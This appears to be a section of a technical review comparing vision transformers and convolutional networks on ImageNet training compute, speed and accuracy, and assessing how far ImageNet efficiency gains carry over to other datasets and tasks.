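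Training recipes affect accuracy so much that comparisons between architectures are hard to trust. *Three things everyone should know about Vision Transformers* (2022) lists ViT-L accuracies from 74.0% to 83.0% after 300 epochs on ImageNet, and DeiT III's recipe reached 84.1%. Using one recipe for every network doesn't fully solve the problem. When Touvron and colleagues applied the DeiT III recipe to Swin-B, which restricts attention to small windows of the image, its accuracy fell from the published 83.5% to 82.2%.

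#### Hybrids and transformers with convolutional features

Some vision transformers restore a few of the assumptions built into convolutional networks. PiT, for example, shrinks the grid of tokens as the network gets deeper. When trained with DeiT III's 400-epoch recipe, PiT-S and ViT-S both reached 80.4% accuracy, but PiT-S needed 2.9 billion multiply-adds per image and ViT-S needed 4.6 billion, about 1.6 times as many.

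*MobileViT* (2021) describes a small network for phones that combines convolutions and attention. With about 2.5 million weights, it was 5 percentage points more accurate than a MobileNetV2 with a similar number of weights, but the comparison did not match the models on compute. It needed only basic data augmentation during training.

### A ResNet rebuilt with a transformer's design

In *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022) tested whether transformers do better than ResNets because of attention. They changed a ResNet-50 step by step to resemble a Swin transformer, but used only convolutions to mix information between positions. If attention is the reason transformers do better, a network without it shouldn't be able to catch up.

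| Change | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with its original recipe, 90 epochs | 76.1% |
| Transformer recipe, 300 epochs | 78.8% |
| More layers in the third of the four stages | 79.4% |
| First layer cuts the image into 4 × 4 patches | 79.5% |
| Depthwise convolutions and more channels | 80.5% |
| Inverted blocks, as in MobileNetV2 | 80.6% |
| Depthwise layer moved to the start of the block | 79.9% |
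| Depthwise filters enlarged from 3 × 3 to 7 × 7 | 80.6% |
| Fewer activation functions, of a smoother kind | 81.3% |
| Fewer and different normalization layers | 81.5% |
| Separate layers for shrinking the grid | 82.0% |

ConvNeXt-T uses 4.5 billion multiply-adds per image, the same as Swin-T, which reached 81.3% accuracy. Of the 5.9 percentage points of accuracy gained, 2.7 came from the training recipe and 3.2 from design changes, none of which added attention. Most of the changes were already known from earlier convolutional networks, but nobody had combined them.

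ConvNeXt shrinks its grid in stages, while a plain ViT keeps the same 14 × 14 grid throughout. To remove this difference, Liu's team also tested versions of ConvNeXt with a constant grid, matched to ViT-S, ViT-B and ViT-L in size and operations. These versions reached 79.7%, 82.0% and 82.6% accuracy, against 79.8%, 81.8% and 82.6% for the transformers. The transformer results came from other teams' training recipes, and DeiT III soon improved on them, so the comparison shows only that convolutions could equal attention under the recipes of early 2022.

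### Compute to reach low and high accuracies from scratch

Published epoch and operation counts show which family needs less compute to reach a given accuracy when trained from scratch. EfficientNetV2 (Tan and Le, 2021) is the strongest convolutional competitor at high accuracies. Tan and Le searched for networks that train quickly and increased the image size during training. They also strengthened the distortions applied to the images as the size increased, which kept the smaller images from reducing the final accuracy.

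The published operation counts for EfficientNetV2 refer to the large images used in testing, so they overstate the cost of training. For the smallest version, EfficientNetV2-S, the count is 8.8 billion multiply-adds at 384 pixels, but the training images grow from 128 to 300 pixels in four equal steps. The average during training is therefore

8.8 × (128² + 185² + 243² + 300²) ÷ (4 × 384²) ≈ 3.0 billion.

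Over 350 epochs, this comes to 4.0 × 10¹⁸ multiply-adds with the backward passes. The same calculation for other networks gives:

| Target, top-1 | Convolutional network | Compute (10¹⁸ multiply-adds) | Transformer | Compute (10¹⁸ multiply-adds) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 76% | EfficientNet-B1, 71 epochs | 0.19 | ViT-S, 90 epochs | 1.6 | 8 |
| about 78% | ResNet-50, short recipe | 0.8 | ViT-S, 150 epochs | 2.6 | 3 |
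| about 84% | EfficientNetV2-S (83.9%) | 4.0 | ViT-S, fine-tuned at 384 pixels (83.4%) | 15 | 4 |
| about 85% | EfficientNetV2-M (85.1%) | 10 | ViT-B, fine-tuned at 384 pixels (85.0%) | 44 | 4 |
| about 86% | EfficientNetV2-L (85.7%) | 23 | ViT-L, fine-tuned at 384 pixels (85.8%) | 153 | 7 |

The convolutional network needs less compute at every target. The last three transformer figures assume 800 epochs of training before fine-tuning, because the accuracies that Touvron and colleagues list for the same networks at 224 pixels match those of their 800-epoch runs. If the runs took only 400 epochs, the ratios would be between 2 and 4.

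The figures exclude the compute used in the search that produced EfficientNetV2. Tan and Le trained up to 1,000 candidate networks for about 10 epochs each, which is as many epochs as 28 final training runs. Unless that compute is divided among many users, it would probably exceed what EfficientNetV2 saves over a transformer at 84% accuracy.

No one has published how many epochs a transformer needs to reach AlexNet's accuracy, but the standard designs almost certainly can't match the 2019 record for training compute. EfficientNet-B0 took four epochs at 0.39 billion multiply-adds per image. The smallest standard transformer, ViT-Ti, needs 1.3 billion per image, so it would have to reach that accuracy in 1.2 epochs to use the same compute. ViT-S would have to do so in a third of an epoch. In the recipe of Beyer and colleagues, the warm-up alone lasts eight epochs and uses 24 times as much compute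 as EfficientNet-B0's whole run. Smaller images or larger patches would reduce a transformer's compute, though nobody seems to have tried this for such a low accuracy target. ViT-S would use less compute than AlexNet if it reached the same accuracy within 15 epochs, which is more plausible.

*ViT-5* (2026) combines refinements to the standard transformer components and raises the top accuracy for vision transformers. It reports 86.0% for its large version at 384 pixels, after training on ImageNet alone with a slightly modified DeiT III recipe. It compares this with 85.5% for the best convolutional network, but others have scored higher. EfficientNetV2-L reaches 85.7%, and Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023), in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, cite 86.8% for NFNet-F5, a very large convolutional network without batch normalization, also trained only on ImageNet.

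On smaller datasets, the evidence also slightly favours convolutions. Touvron and colleagues trained models from scratch on CIFAR-10, using up to 7,200 epochs to make up for the dataset having only 50,000 images. RegNetY-16GF reached 98.0% accuracy and DeiT-B reached 97.5%. Distillation raised DeiT-B to 98.5%.

### Pretraining on larger datasets

The full ImageNet collection of about 14 million images, known as ImageNet-21k, lies between ordinary ImageNet and JFT in size. Liu and colleagues and Touvron and colleagues both pretrained on it for 90 epochs and fine-tuned at 224 pixels:

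| Network | Type | Multiply-adds per image | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | transformer | 17.6 billion | 85.2% |
| ConvNeXt-B | convolutional | 15.4 billion | 85.8% |
| ViT-L | transformer | 61.6 billion | 86.8% |
| ConvNeXt-L | convolutional | 34.4 billion | 86.6% |
| ConvNeXt-XL | convolutional | 60.9 billion | 87.0% |

ConvNeXt is slightly more accurate for the same compute. With 240 epochs of pretraining instead of 90, ViT-L also reached 87.0%. The training recipes differ, so gaps of a few tenths of a point mean little, but the results contradict the common belief that transformers outperform convolutional networks once the dataset is larger than ImageNet.

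Smith and colleagues tested the belief at a much larger scale. They pretrained NFNets on JFT-4B, which has about 4 billion labelled images, in runs of 400 to 110,000 TPU-v4 core-hours. They used the original NFNet design from 2021, about when the first vision transformers appeared. Error on held-out images fell as a power law in compute, as it does for transformers.

To compare the networks on one type of chip, they measured how fast the published transformers train on a TPU-v4 and estimated what their pretraining would have cost there:

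| Network | Type | Top-1 accuracy | TPU-v4 core-hours | TPU-v3 core-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | convolutional | 90.3% | 110,000 | about 250,000 |
| SoViT-400m/14 | transformer | 90.3% | 130,000 | 230,000 |
| ViT-g/14 | transformer | 90.2% | 120,000 | 210,000 |
| ViT-G/14 | transformer | 90.45% | 280,000 | over 500,000 |

(The paper gives NFNet-F7+ "250 TPU-v3 core hours", but the other figures show that this must mean 250,000.)

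NFNet-F7+ uses slightly less compute than the two transformers of similar accuracy on the newer chip and slightly more on the older one. Smith and colleagues note that they had optimised NFNets for the TPU-v4. The transformers also trained on an earlier version of the dataset, with about 3 billion images, and the compute estimates are rough, so the comparison is best treated as a tie.

The tie suggests that the original two- to fourfold saving was a gain over ResNets in particular. Smith's team argue that many studies of transformers used weak convolutional baselines, usually the original ResNet, and that there is no strong evidence that pretrained transformers have an advantage in a fair comparison. They add that transformers may still be more practical in some settings, because similar components can process both images and text.

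### Speed and memory on real hardware

Transformers consist mostly of large matrix multiplications, which suit graphics cards, so they lose less time than operation counts suggest. Touvron and colleagues timed trained networks on a V100 card with a mixture of 16-bit and 32-bit numbers. Multiplying the speed by the operations per image gives the rate at which each network used the card:

| Network | Top-1 accuracy | Multiply-adds per image | Images per second | Trillion multiply-adds per second | Peak memory |
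|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 83.8% | 17.5 billion | 831 | 14.5 | 2.1 GB |
| ConvNeXt-B | 83.8% | 15.4 billion | 563 | 8.7 | 3.0 GB |
| Swin-B | 83.5% | 15.4 billion | 532 | 8.2 | 4.7 GB |
| EfficientNetV2-S | 83.9% | 8.5 billion | 874 | 7.4 | 4.5 GB |
| EfficientNet-B5 | 83.6% | 9.9 billion | 268 | 2.7 | 11.0 GB |

ViT-B needs twice as many operations as EfficientNetV2-S but is only 5% slower. ViT-B is also three times as fast as EfficientNet-B5, which needs far fewer operations.

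The ranking depends on the software and the number format. Liu and colleagues also used a V100 but measured 302 images per second for ViT-B and 292 for ConvNeXt-B, so ViT-B led by 3% instead of 48%. The mixed number format probably explains most of the change, since it lets networks use the card's fast matrix-multiplication units. On phones, as earlier timings showed, transformers tend to be slower than convolutional networks with similar operation counts.

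Designers of convolutional networks have also accepted more arithmetic to gain speed. Tan and Le replaced the depthwise convolutions in the early layers of EfficientNet-B4 with ordinary ones. This raised the operations per image from 4.5 billion to 7.5 billion, yet the network trained 38% faster on TPUs and its accuracy rose from 82.8% to 83.1%. EfficientNetV2 uses this change in its early layers.

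These are some of their training times, adjusted to 32 TPU cores:

| Network | Training data | Top-1 accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B7 | ImageNet | 84.7% | 139 hours |
| BotNet-T7, a hybrid with attention | ImageNet | 84.7% | 95 hours |
| EfficientNetV2-M | ImageNet | 85.1% | 13 hours |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 85.3% | 172 hours |
| EfficientNetV2-L | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 86.8% | 26 hours |

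EfficientNetV2-L trained 6.6 times as fast as ViT-L/16 and was more accurate. However, the transformer used the original 2020 training recipe, and DeiT III later improved on that recipe's accuracy by nearly two points on the same dataset. Part of EfficientNetV2's advantage also comes from increasing the image size during training. When Tan and Le trained EfficientNet-B7 this way, its training time fell from 139 hours to 54. EfficientNetV2-M still trained four times as fast because of its design.

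A transformer with a good training recipe can also train quickly. The 90-epoch ViT-S run of Beyer and colleagues took six and a half hours on eight TPU cores, or 52 core-hours. At the same speed, their 300-epoch run, which reached 80.0% accuracy, would have taken about 173 core-hours. EfficientNetV2-S took 227 core-hours to reach 83.9%. The two teams used different software, so the comparison is approximate, but it favors the convolutional network more than the comparison of inference speeds does, since EfficientNetV2-S was 3.9 points more accurate with about 30% more training time.

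Neither family clearly uses less memory in training. In tests by Liu and colleagues, ViT-B used 9.1 GB and the ConvNeXt with a constant grid used 7.7 GB. But Dosovitskiy and colleagues could fit larger batches onto a TPU core with large transformers than with comparable ResNets.

The largest matched benchmark mainly compares transformers with one another. For *Which Transformer to Favor* (2023, updated 2025), Nauen, Palacio and colleagues trained more than 45 networks with one recipe based on DeiT III, using 90 epochs of pretraining on ImageNet-21k and 50 epochs on ImageNet. They measured accuracy against fine-tuning time, training memory, inference speed and inference memory. On each of the first three measures, no other model was both more accurate and more efficient than the plain ViT, though most were designed to be more efficient. Hybrids of attention and convolution used the least memory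 for inference.

Nauen and colleagues also found that enlarging the network raised accuracy with less loss of speed than enlarging the images. The best networks fine-tuned at 384 pixels ran two to four times slower than equally accurate ones at 224. Operation counts correlated fairly well with training memory (0.85), but less well with training time (0.72) and inference time (0.48).

The benchmark uses ResNet-50 as its convolutional baseline and doesn't include ConvNeXt or EfficientNetV2. Its results show that later changes to the transformer brought little improvement in speed, but they don't show whether the plain ViT trains faster than the best convolutional networks.

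## Tests of how far ImageNet results carry over to other vision tasks

Most published tests of whether ImageNet results carry over to the rest of computer vision examine whether a network that scores higher on ImageNet is better at vision in general. Fewer examine whether methods that reduce the compute needed to train on ImageNet also reduce it for other tasks, although the broader importance of the 44-fold estimate depends on this.

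In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) offer a way to sort these tests using validity theory, the study of what can be concluded from a person's score on a psychological test. Drawing a conclusion about image classification from an ImageNet score requires three inferences, each with its own assumptions. Generalisation extends the score to new photographs collected in the same way, and extrapolation extends it to other datasets. Conceptualisation extends it to image classification itself, which requires that the categories, photographs and scoring rule capture the task.

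### New photographs of the same categories

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, repeated the procedure that had produced ImageNet's validation images. They searched Flickr for photographs from a similar period, gave Mechanical Turk workers the original instructions and selected 10,000 images. Networks typically lost 11 to 14 percentage points of top-1 accuracy:

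| Network | Original images | New images |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% |
| VGG-19 with batch normalization | 74.2% | 61.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% |
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% |

A straight line fits the results closely:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2%

Recht and colleagues conclude that accuracy dropped because the new photographs are a little harder. When they kept only the easiest candidate photographs, they recovered the original accuracies almost exactly. If the drop had come from years of tuning networks on the same 50,000 validation images, the newest networks should have lost the most accuracy, but they lost slightly less than the older ones. The smaller Flickr test of speed-optimised networks also showed little sign of excessive tuning.

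Freiesleben and Zezulka take these results to support inferences about rankings, but not about accuracy figures. For an efficiency factor to carry over, networks that are equally accurate on one set of photographs must also be equally accurate on another, which is a stronger condition than stable rankings but weaker than stable accuracy. The straight-line relationship between accuracy on the old and new images implies that this roughly holds, so moving the target from 56.5% on the old images to 44% on the new ones should leave the factor about the same. However, Recht and colleagues tested fully trained networks, and EfficientNet-B0 after four epochs might not fall on the line.

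The drop in accuracy on a new dataset depends on how people choose the photographs. Shirali and Hardt report in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION* that networks trained on ImageNet do much worse on LAIONet, a similar collection chosen by caption alone. People who look at the pictures while choosing them tend to favour typical examples, which may be why ImageNet's photographs are unusually simple.

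### Errors in the labels

A network can also gain accuracy by learning the habits of ImageNet's labellers. To test how much this matters, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, collected new labels for the validation images. Five people judged each label suggested by a varied set of networks, and an image could have more than one accepted label. Each extra point of accuracy on the original labels came with 0.86 points on the new ones among the less accurate half of the networks tested, but only 0.51 among the more accurate half.

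Most ImageNet photographs labelled "desktop computer" also contain a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, so a perfect classifier that chose at random among the correct answers would match the original label about 30% of the time. Two leading networks matched it 71% of the time, which they could do only by learning which object the labellers tended to name. Learning these habits makes gains at high accuracies look larger than they are. The effect is probably much smaller at AlexNet's accuracy, where the old and new labels give similar measures of progress.

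Label errors also make networks look somewhat less accurate than they are. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) had a panel of five examine all 676 apparent mistakes that a vision transformer with 3 billion weights made on 20,000 images that already had multiple labels. The panel judged that 298 of these were correct or unclear answers, or involved a faulty label, which raised the network's accuracy from 96.3% to 97.9%. About 41% of the remaining 378 were major errors that a person would find obvious, such as calling dough a jigsaw puzzle.

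In the most thorough relabelling so far, *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), Volkov, Kisel and colleagues judged about 12% of the 50,000 validation labels to be wrong, including those on the 3.8% of images that show nothing from any ImageNet category. A third of the images deserve several labels. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), which covers 625 of the categories, gives similar figures, with about 5% of images showing nothing from any category and about 40% deserving several labels. The organisers' own early check had found only five errors in 1,500 test images. One likely reason for the difference is that a label can look reasonable until the checker sees the alternatives, as when a school bus is labelled "passenger car".

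The new labels change some rankings:

| Network | Original labels | New labels |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetV2 | 87.1% | 88.2% |
| SigLIP 2 (giant) | 86.7% | 89.0% |
| DINOv3 | 86.5% | 87.7% |
| SigLIP 2 | 85.8% | 88.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.5% | 77.6% |

(Both columns leave out images with no valid category.)

EfficientNetV2 scores higher than both SigLIP 2 networks on ImageNet's original labels but lower on the corrected ones. Volkov and colleagues find that the networks least dependent on labelled training data gain the most accuracy from the corrected labels. A lead of a point or two on ImageNet is therefore weak evidence of better vision when the networks were trained differently. The relabelling has its own biases, since the annotators weren't wildlife experts and saw suggestions from other models.

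### Other datasets

For extrapolation, the classic study is Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018), *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* They took 16 convolutional networks with ImageNet accuracies between 71.6% and 80.8% and tested them on 12 other datasets, including food, birds, cars and textures. They compared ImageNet accuracy with average accuracy on the other datasets in three settings:

| Use of the network | Correlation |
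|---|---|
| Pretrained on ImageNet, with only a new final classifier | 0.99 |
| Pretrained on ImageNet, then fine-tuned | 0.96 |
| Trained from scratch on the new dataset | 0.55 |

The last row is the most comparable to the 44-fold estimate because both concern training from scratch. The correlation in that row was 0.86 on the larger datasets. On the seven datasets with fewer than 10,000 training images, it was 0.29, which isn't statistically distinguishable from zero.

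Improvements in network design carried over better than some improvements in training. Four common training choices, including label smoothing and dropout, changed ImageNet accuracy by less than a percentage point. But when Kornblith and colleagues kept the pretrained weights fixed, these choices lowered accuracy on the other datasets by about as much as switching from the best network to the worst. Fine-tuning the weights removed most of this loss. The nine-month halving time includes more training improvements than the 16-month one, so it may be less useful for estimating progress on other tasks.

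For *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built a dataset as unlike ImageNet as possible but matching its scale. It has 1,000 unrelated categories with 1,000 images each, and the images were selected by caption without human checking. They trained nine designs on it from scratch, from AlexNet to vision transformers, with the same tuning budget for each. The designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Accuracy rose from about 40% for AlexNet to about 60% for EfficientNetV2-L, the best network, compared with 57% and 85% on ImageNet. EfficientNetV2-L's accuracy was therefore about 1.5 times AlexNet's on both datasets.

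This is good evidence that a different dataset would have favoured the same designs. Freiesleben and Zezulka consider such stable rankings enough to justify using ImageNet to track engineering progress. The experiment doesn't give efficiency factors, because the training schedules ranged from 90 to 600 epochs and Salaudeen and Hardt compared only final accuracy. They also found that the ImageNet recipes often needed adjusting before the networks trained well.

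#### Designs compared at equal compute

Tuggener, Schmidhuber and Stadelmann (2021), in *Is it enough to optimize CNN architectures on ImageNet?*, came closer to testing efficiency. They generated 500 random convolutional networks, each needing 360 to 400 million operations per image, and trained every one from scratch on ImageNet and eight other datasets. On each dataset, all the networks trained for the same number of epochs, so differences in error show which designs make the best use of a roughly fixed amount of compute.

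Designs that did well on ImageNet also did well on photographs of insects and, to a lesser degree, on coral reefs and skin lesions. On photographs of power lines and natural scenes, they tended to do worse than other designs. The number of categories explains part of this. When Tuggener and colleagues cut ImageNet down to two random categories, the designs' errors were almost unrelated to their errors on the full set.

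These results don't necessarily conflict with *ImageNot*. The 500 networks are variations on one kind of building block, whereas AlexNet and EfficientNet differ by many inventions. Large design changes seem to carry over to other datasets more reliably than small adjustments. This is a reason for caution about architecture search, which makes many small adjustments for a single dataset.

### Images from practical applications

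Most of these datasets consist of pictures from the web, as ImageNet does. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, chose six that people had collected for a practical purpose. They fine-tuned 19 pretrained networks on each, from AlexNet to ConvNeXt, and tuned the settings extensively. For networks above 70% on ImageNet, they fitted a line to the results:

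| Task | Correlation with ImageNet accuracy | Gain per ImageNet point |
|---|---|---|
| Animals in camera-trap pictures | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Diabetic eye disease | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Proteins in microscope images | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Melanoma | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Diseases of cassava leaves | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Land use in satellite images | 0.05 | 0.00 |

(Each task has its own measure of performance, rescaled to run from 0 to 100.)

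On four of the six tasks, designs newer than VGG brought little or no improvement. Most networks scored above 99% on the satellite task, but the eye-disease task still had room for improvement. Larger images, stronger distortions and extra training photographs raised the eye-disease score by at least three points. With these changes, a ResNet-50 did as well as a network with a newer design.

Fang and colleagues suspect that the source of the images matters. Their six datasets differ more from ImageNet than the web datasets do, by a standard statistical measure. They found that the number of categories, the size of the dataset and the size of the network did not explain the result. Even ImageNet rankings are therefore a poor guide to some practical tasks once networks pass about 70% accuracy.

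Savings in operations per image may carry over almost completely to a task where gains in accuracy don't. If accuracy on the task hardly depends on the network, the user can choose the one that needs the least computation. In a public contest on the cassava images, the winner's MobileNet, a network designed for phones, scored 89.4%, while an EfficientNet-B4 scored 89.5% and a vision transformer scored 88.8%.

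### Training compute for other tasks

To answer the second question directly, researchers would need efficiency factors for tasks such as object detection. Very few such factors exist for vision tasks other than classification, and there seems to be no long series of them for detection, segmentation, medical imaging or image generation. MLPerf set fixed targets for detection and medical scans, but it also fixed the network, so its times mostly reflect hardware and software. Indirect evidence is mixed. Kornblith and colleagues cite work in which better ImageNet classifiers made better object detectors, although other choices in the detector's design mattered more.

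Hernandez and Brown do give efficiency factors for translation and two games:

| Task | Older system | Newer system | Efficiency factor | Period | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to French | Seq2Seq | Transformer | 61 | 3 years | 6 months |
| English to French | GNMT | Transformer | 9 | 1 year | 4 months |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero | 8 | 1 year | 4 months |
| Dota 2 | OpenAI Five | OpenAI Five Rerun | 5 | 2 months | 25 days |

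They calculated these from published compute figures and the point at which the newer system caught up. Training Seq2Seq took about 4.0 × 10¹⁹ operations. A full run of the smaller Transformer took 3.3 × 10¹⁸, and it matched Seq2Seq a fifth of the way through:

4.0 × 10¹⁹ ÷ (0.20 × 3.3 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 61

OpenAI lists the Seq2Seq baseline as an ensemble, which combines the outputs of several networks, so part of the gain may come from needing only one network.

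The efficiency factors for games are weaker evidence. Hernandez and Brown warn that they cover short periods and come from single research groups, so their rates are not directly comparable with those for vision and translation. A team also knows where its own first version wasted compute. In Dota 2, the game's makers changed its rules about every two weeks during the original ten months of training, and some of the compute that the second run saved had gone into keeping up with those changes. OpenAI's summary gives the interval between the two runs as three months, which would lengthen the halving time from 25 days to about 39.

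The longest record they cite is from outside machine learning. On a set of 1,892 practical optimisation problems, commercial software doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years with the hardware held fixed. The analyst who reported this ran one of the companies that sold such software and had an incentive to show rapid progress.

### The 7.5-million-fold estimate

Hernandez and Brown's estimate of growth in "effective compute" depends on whether the rate of efficiency gain on ImageNet holds for other tasks. They multiply the 300,000-fold growth in compute used by the largest training runs between 2012 and 2018 by the 25-fold efficiency gain at AlexNet's accuracy. This is valid if every operation in those runs accomplished 25 times as much as it would have with 2012 methods.

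Nobody has measured the efficiency factor for the later systems, and the estimate of 25 comes from small image classifiers. If new methods help more in large runs, as evidence on language models suggests, 25 is too low. If the methods of 2012 could never have matched the later systems' performance, no finite factor exists. The estimate could also be too high for tasks where normalization, sparse layers and other inventions from image recognition help less.

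The total varies widely with the assumed rate:

| Assumption for 2012–2018 | Efficiency factor | Growth in effective compute | Share due to better methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gain outside ImageNet | 1 | 300,000 | 0% |
| ImageNet factor, as published | 25 | 7.5 million | 20% |
| Halving every nine months | 256 | 77 million | 31% |
| Translation's six-month rate throughout | 4,096 | 1.2 billion | 40% |

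(The shares are on a logarithmic scale.)

The 7.5 million figure is therefore best read as an illustration. In every row, larger training runs contribute more than better methods do, although the efficiency factor omits what better methods contributed before a system first reached its target.

### Pretrained models in current practice

Vision systems built in 2025 and 2026 usually start from a network already trained on a far larger collection of images than ImageNet. Common choices are CLIP and the SigLIP networks, which learn to match images with text, and the DINO networks, which learn from unlabeled images. Multimodal language models such as GPT-5.4, Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4 can also name what an image shows. On the corrected ImageNet labels, Volkov and colleagues measured accuracies of 75% to 78% for these three models and 88% to 89% for the SigLIP and DINOv3 networks.

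Pretraining on varied data also helps with some practical tasks. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned several CLIP models on their six datasets, and a large one beat all 19 earlier networks on four of the datasets. When they held the network design fixed, CLIP's training data improved results on camera traps, proteins and cassava leaves but not consistently on the others.

Once such a network exists, reaching AlexNet's accuracy takes very little additional compute if the network needs few examples. CLIP models need no ImageNet training. In the experiments with few labels, another method took a pretrained network to 64% accuracy with one labelled photograph per category. Running a transformer of ViT-L's size over those 1,000 photographs takes about 6 × 10¹³ multiply-adds, a hundredth of what EfficientNet-B0 used to match AlexNet. Running it once over all of ImageNet takes 13 times what EfficientNet-B0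 used.

The pretraining itself is enormously expensive by comparison. ViT-H/14 took an estimated 4 × 10²¹ operations, or 2 × 10²¹ multiply-adds. Whether this saves compute overall depends on how many tasks share it:

tasks needed to break even = pretraining compute ÷ compute saved per task

Training an EfficientNetV2-L from scratch takes 2.3 × 10¹⁹ multiply-adds. If each task would otherwise require this, and adapting the pretrained network takes almost no compute, the pretraining saves compute overall after about 90 tasks. If each task needed only AlexNet's accuracy, which EfficientNet-B0 reaches with 6 × 10¹⁵ multiply-adds, the pretraining would need more than 300,000 tasks to break even. Popular pretrained networks may well have that many uses, but most people choose them for higher accuracy or because few labelled images are available.

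An efficiency factor for pretrained vision systems is meaningless without a rule for counting the compute used in pretraining. OpenAI's list of records avoided this problem by allowing only ImageNet as training data, but that also excluded pretraining on other data, which is how most people now build vision systems.

### ImageNet as a stand-in for computer vision

ImageNet's long record is a major advantage. Researchers have trained on the same photographs and labels since 2012, and no other vision dataset of its size has been used with such a variety of methods. MLPerf dropped its ImageNet task in 2024, which ended one series of training times, but the photographs remain available for new experiments. Many of the inventions also apply beyond ImageNet. Hernandez and Brown describe the five changes they credit with the 44-fold gain as relatively independent of the task, and residual connections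 and normalization are standard in the transformers that process text.

Hernandez and Brown's choice of tasks probably makes progress look faster than it is elsewhere. They studied problems that had attracted heavy investment and on which people agreed AI had advanced a great deal. They expect similar rates only for similar problems, and think the same techniques might bring only small gains on some others, such as certain kinds of reasoning. Problems like classifying cassava disease have received far less attention, and any efficiency gains on them come mostly from work on ImageNet.

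ImageNet is also small by current standards. Most of the 44-fold gain came from needing fewer passes through its 1.28 million photographs. A network trained on billions of web images may process each one only a few times, so the equivalent gain would be training on fewer images in total. Nezhurina and colleagues compared CLIP with MaMMUT in one of the few tests of methods at that scale against a fixed target.
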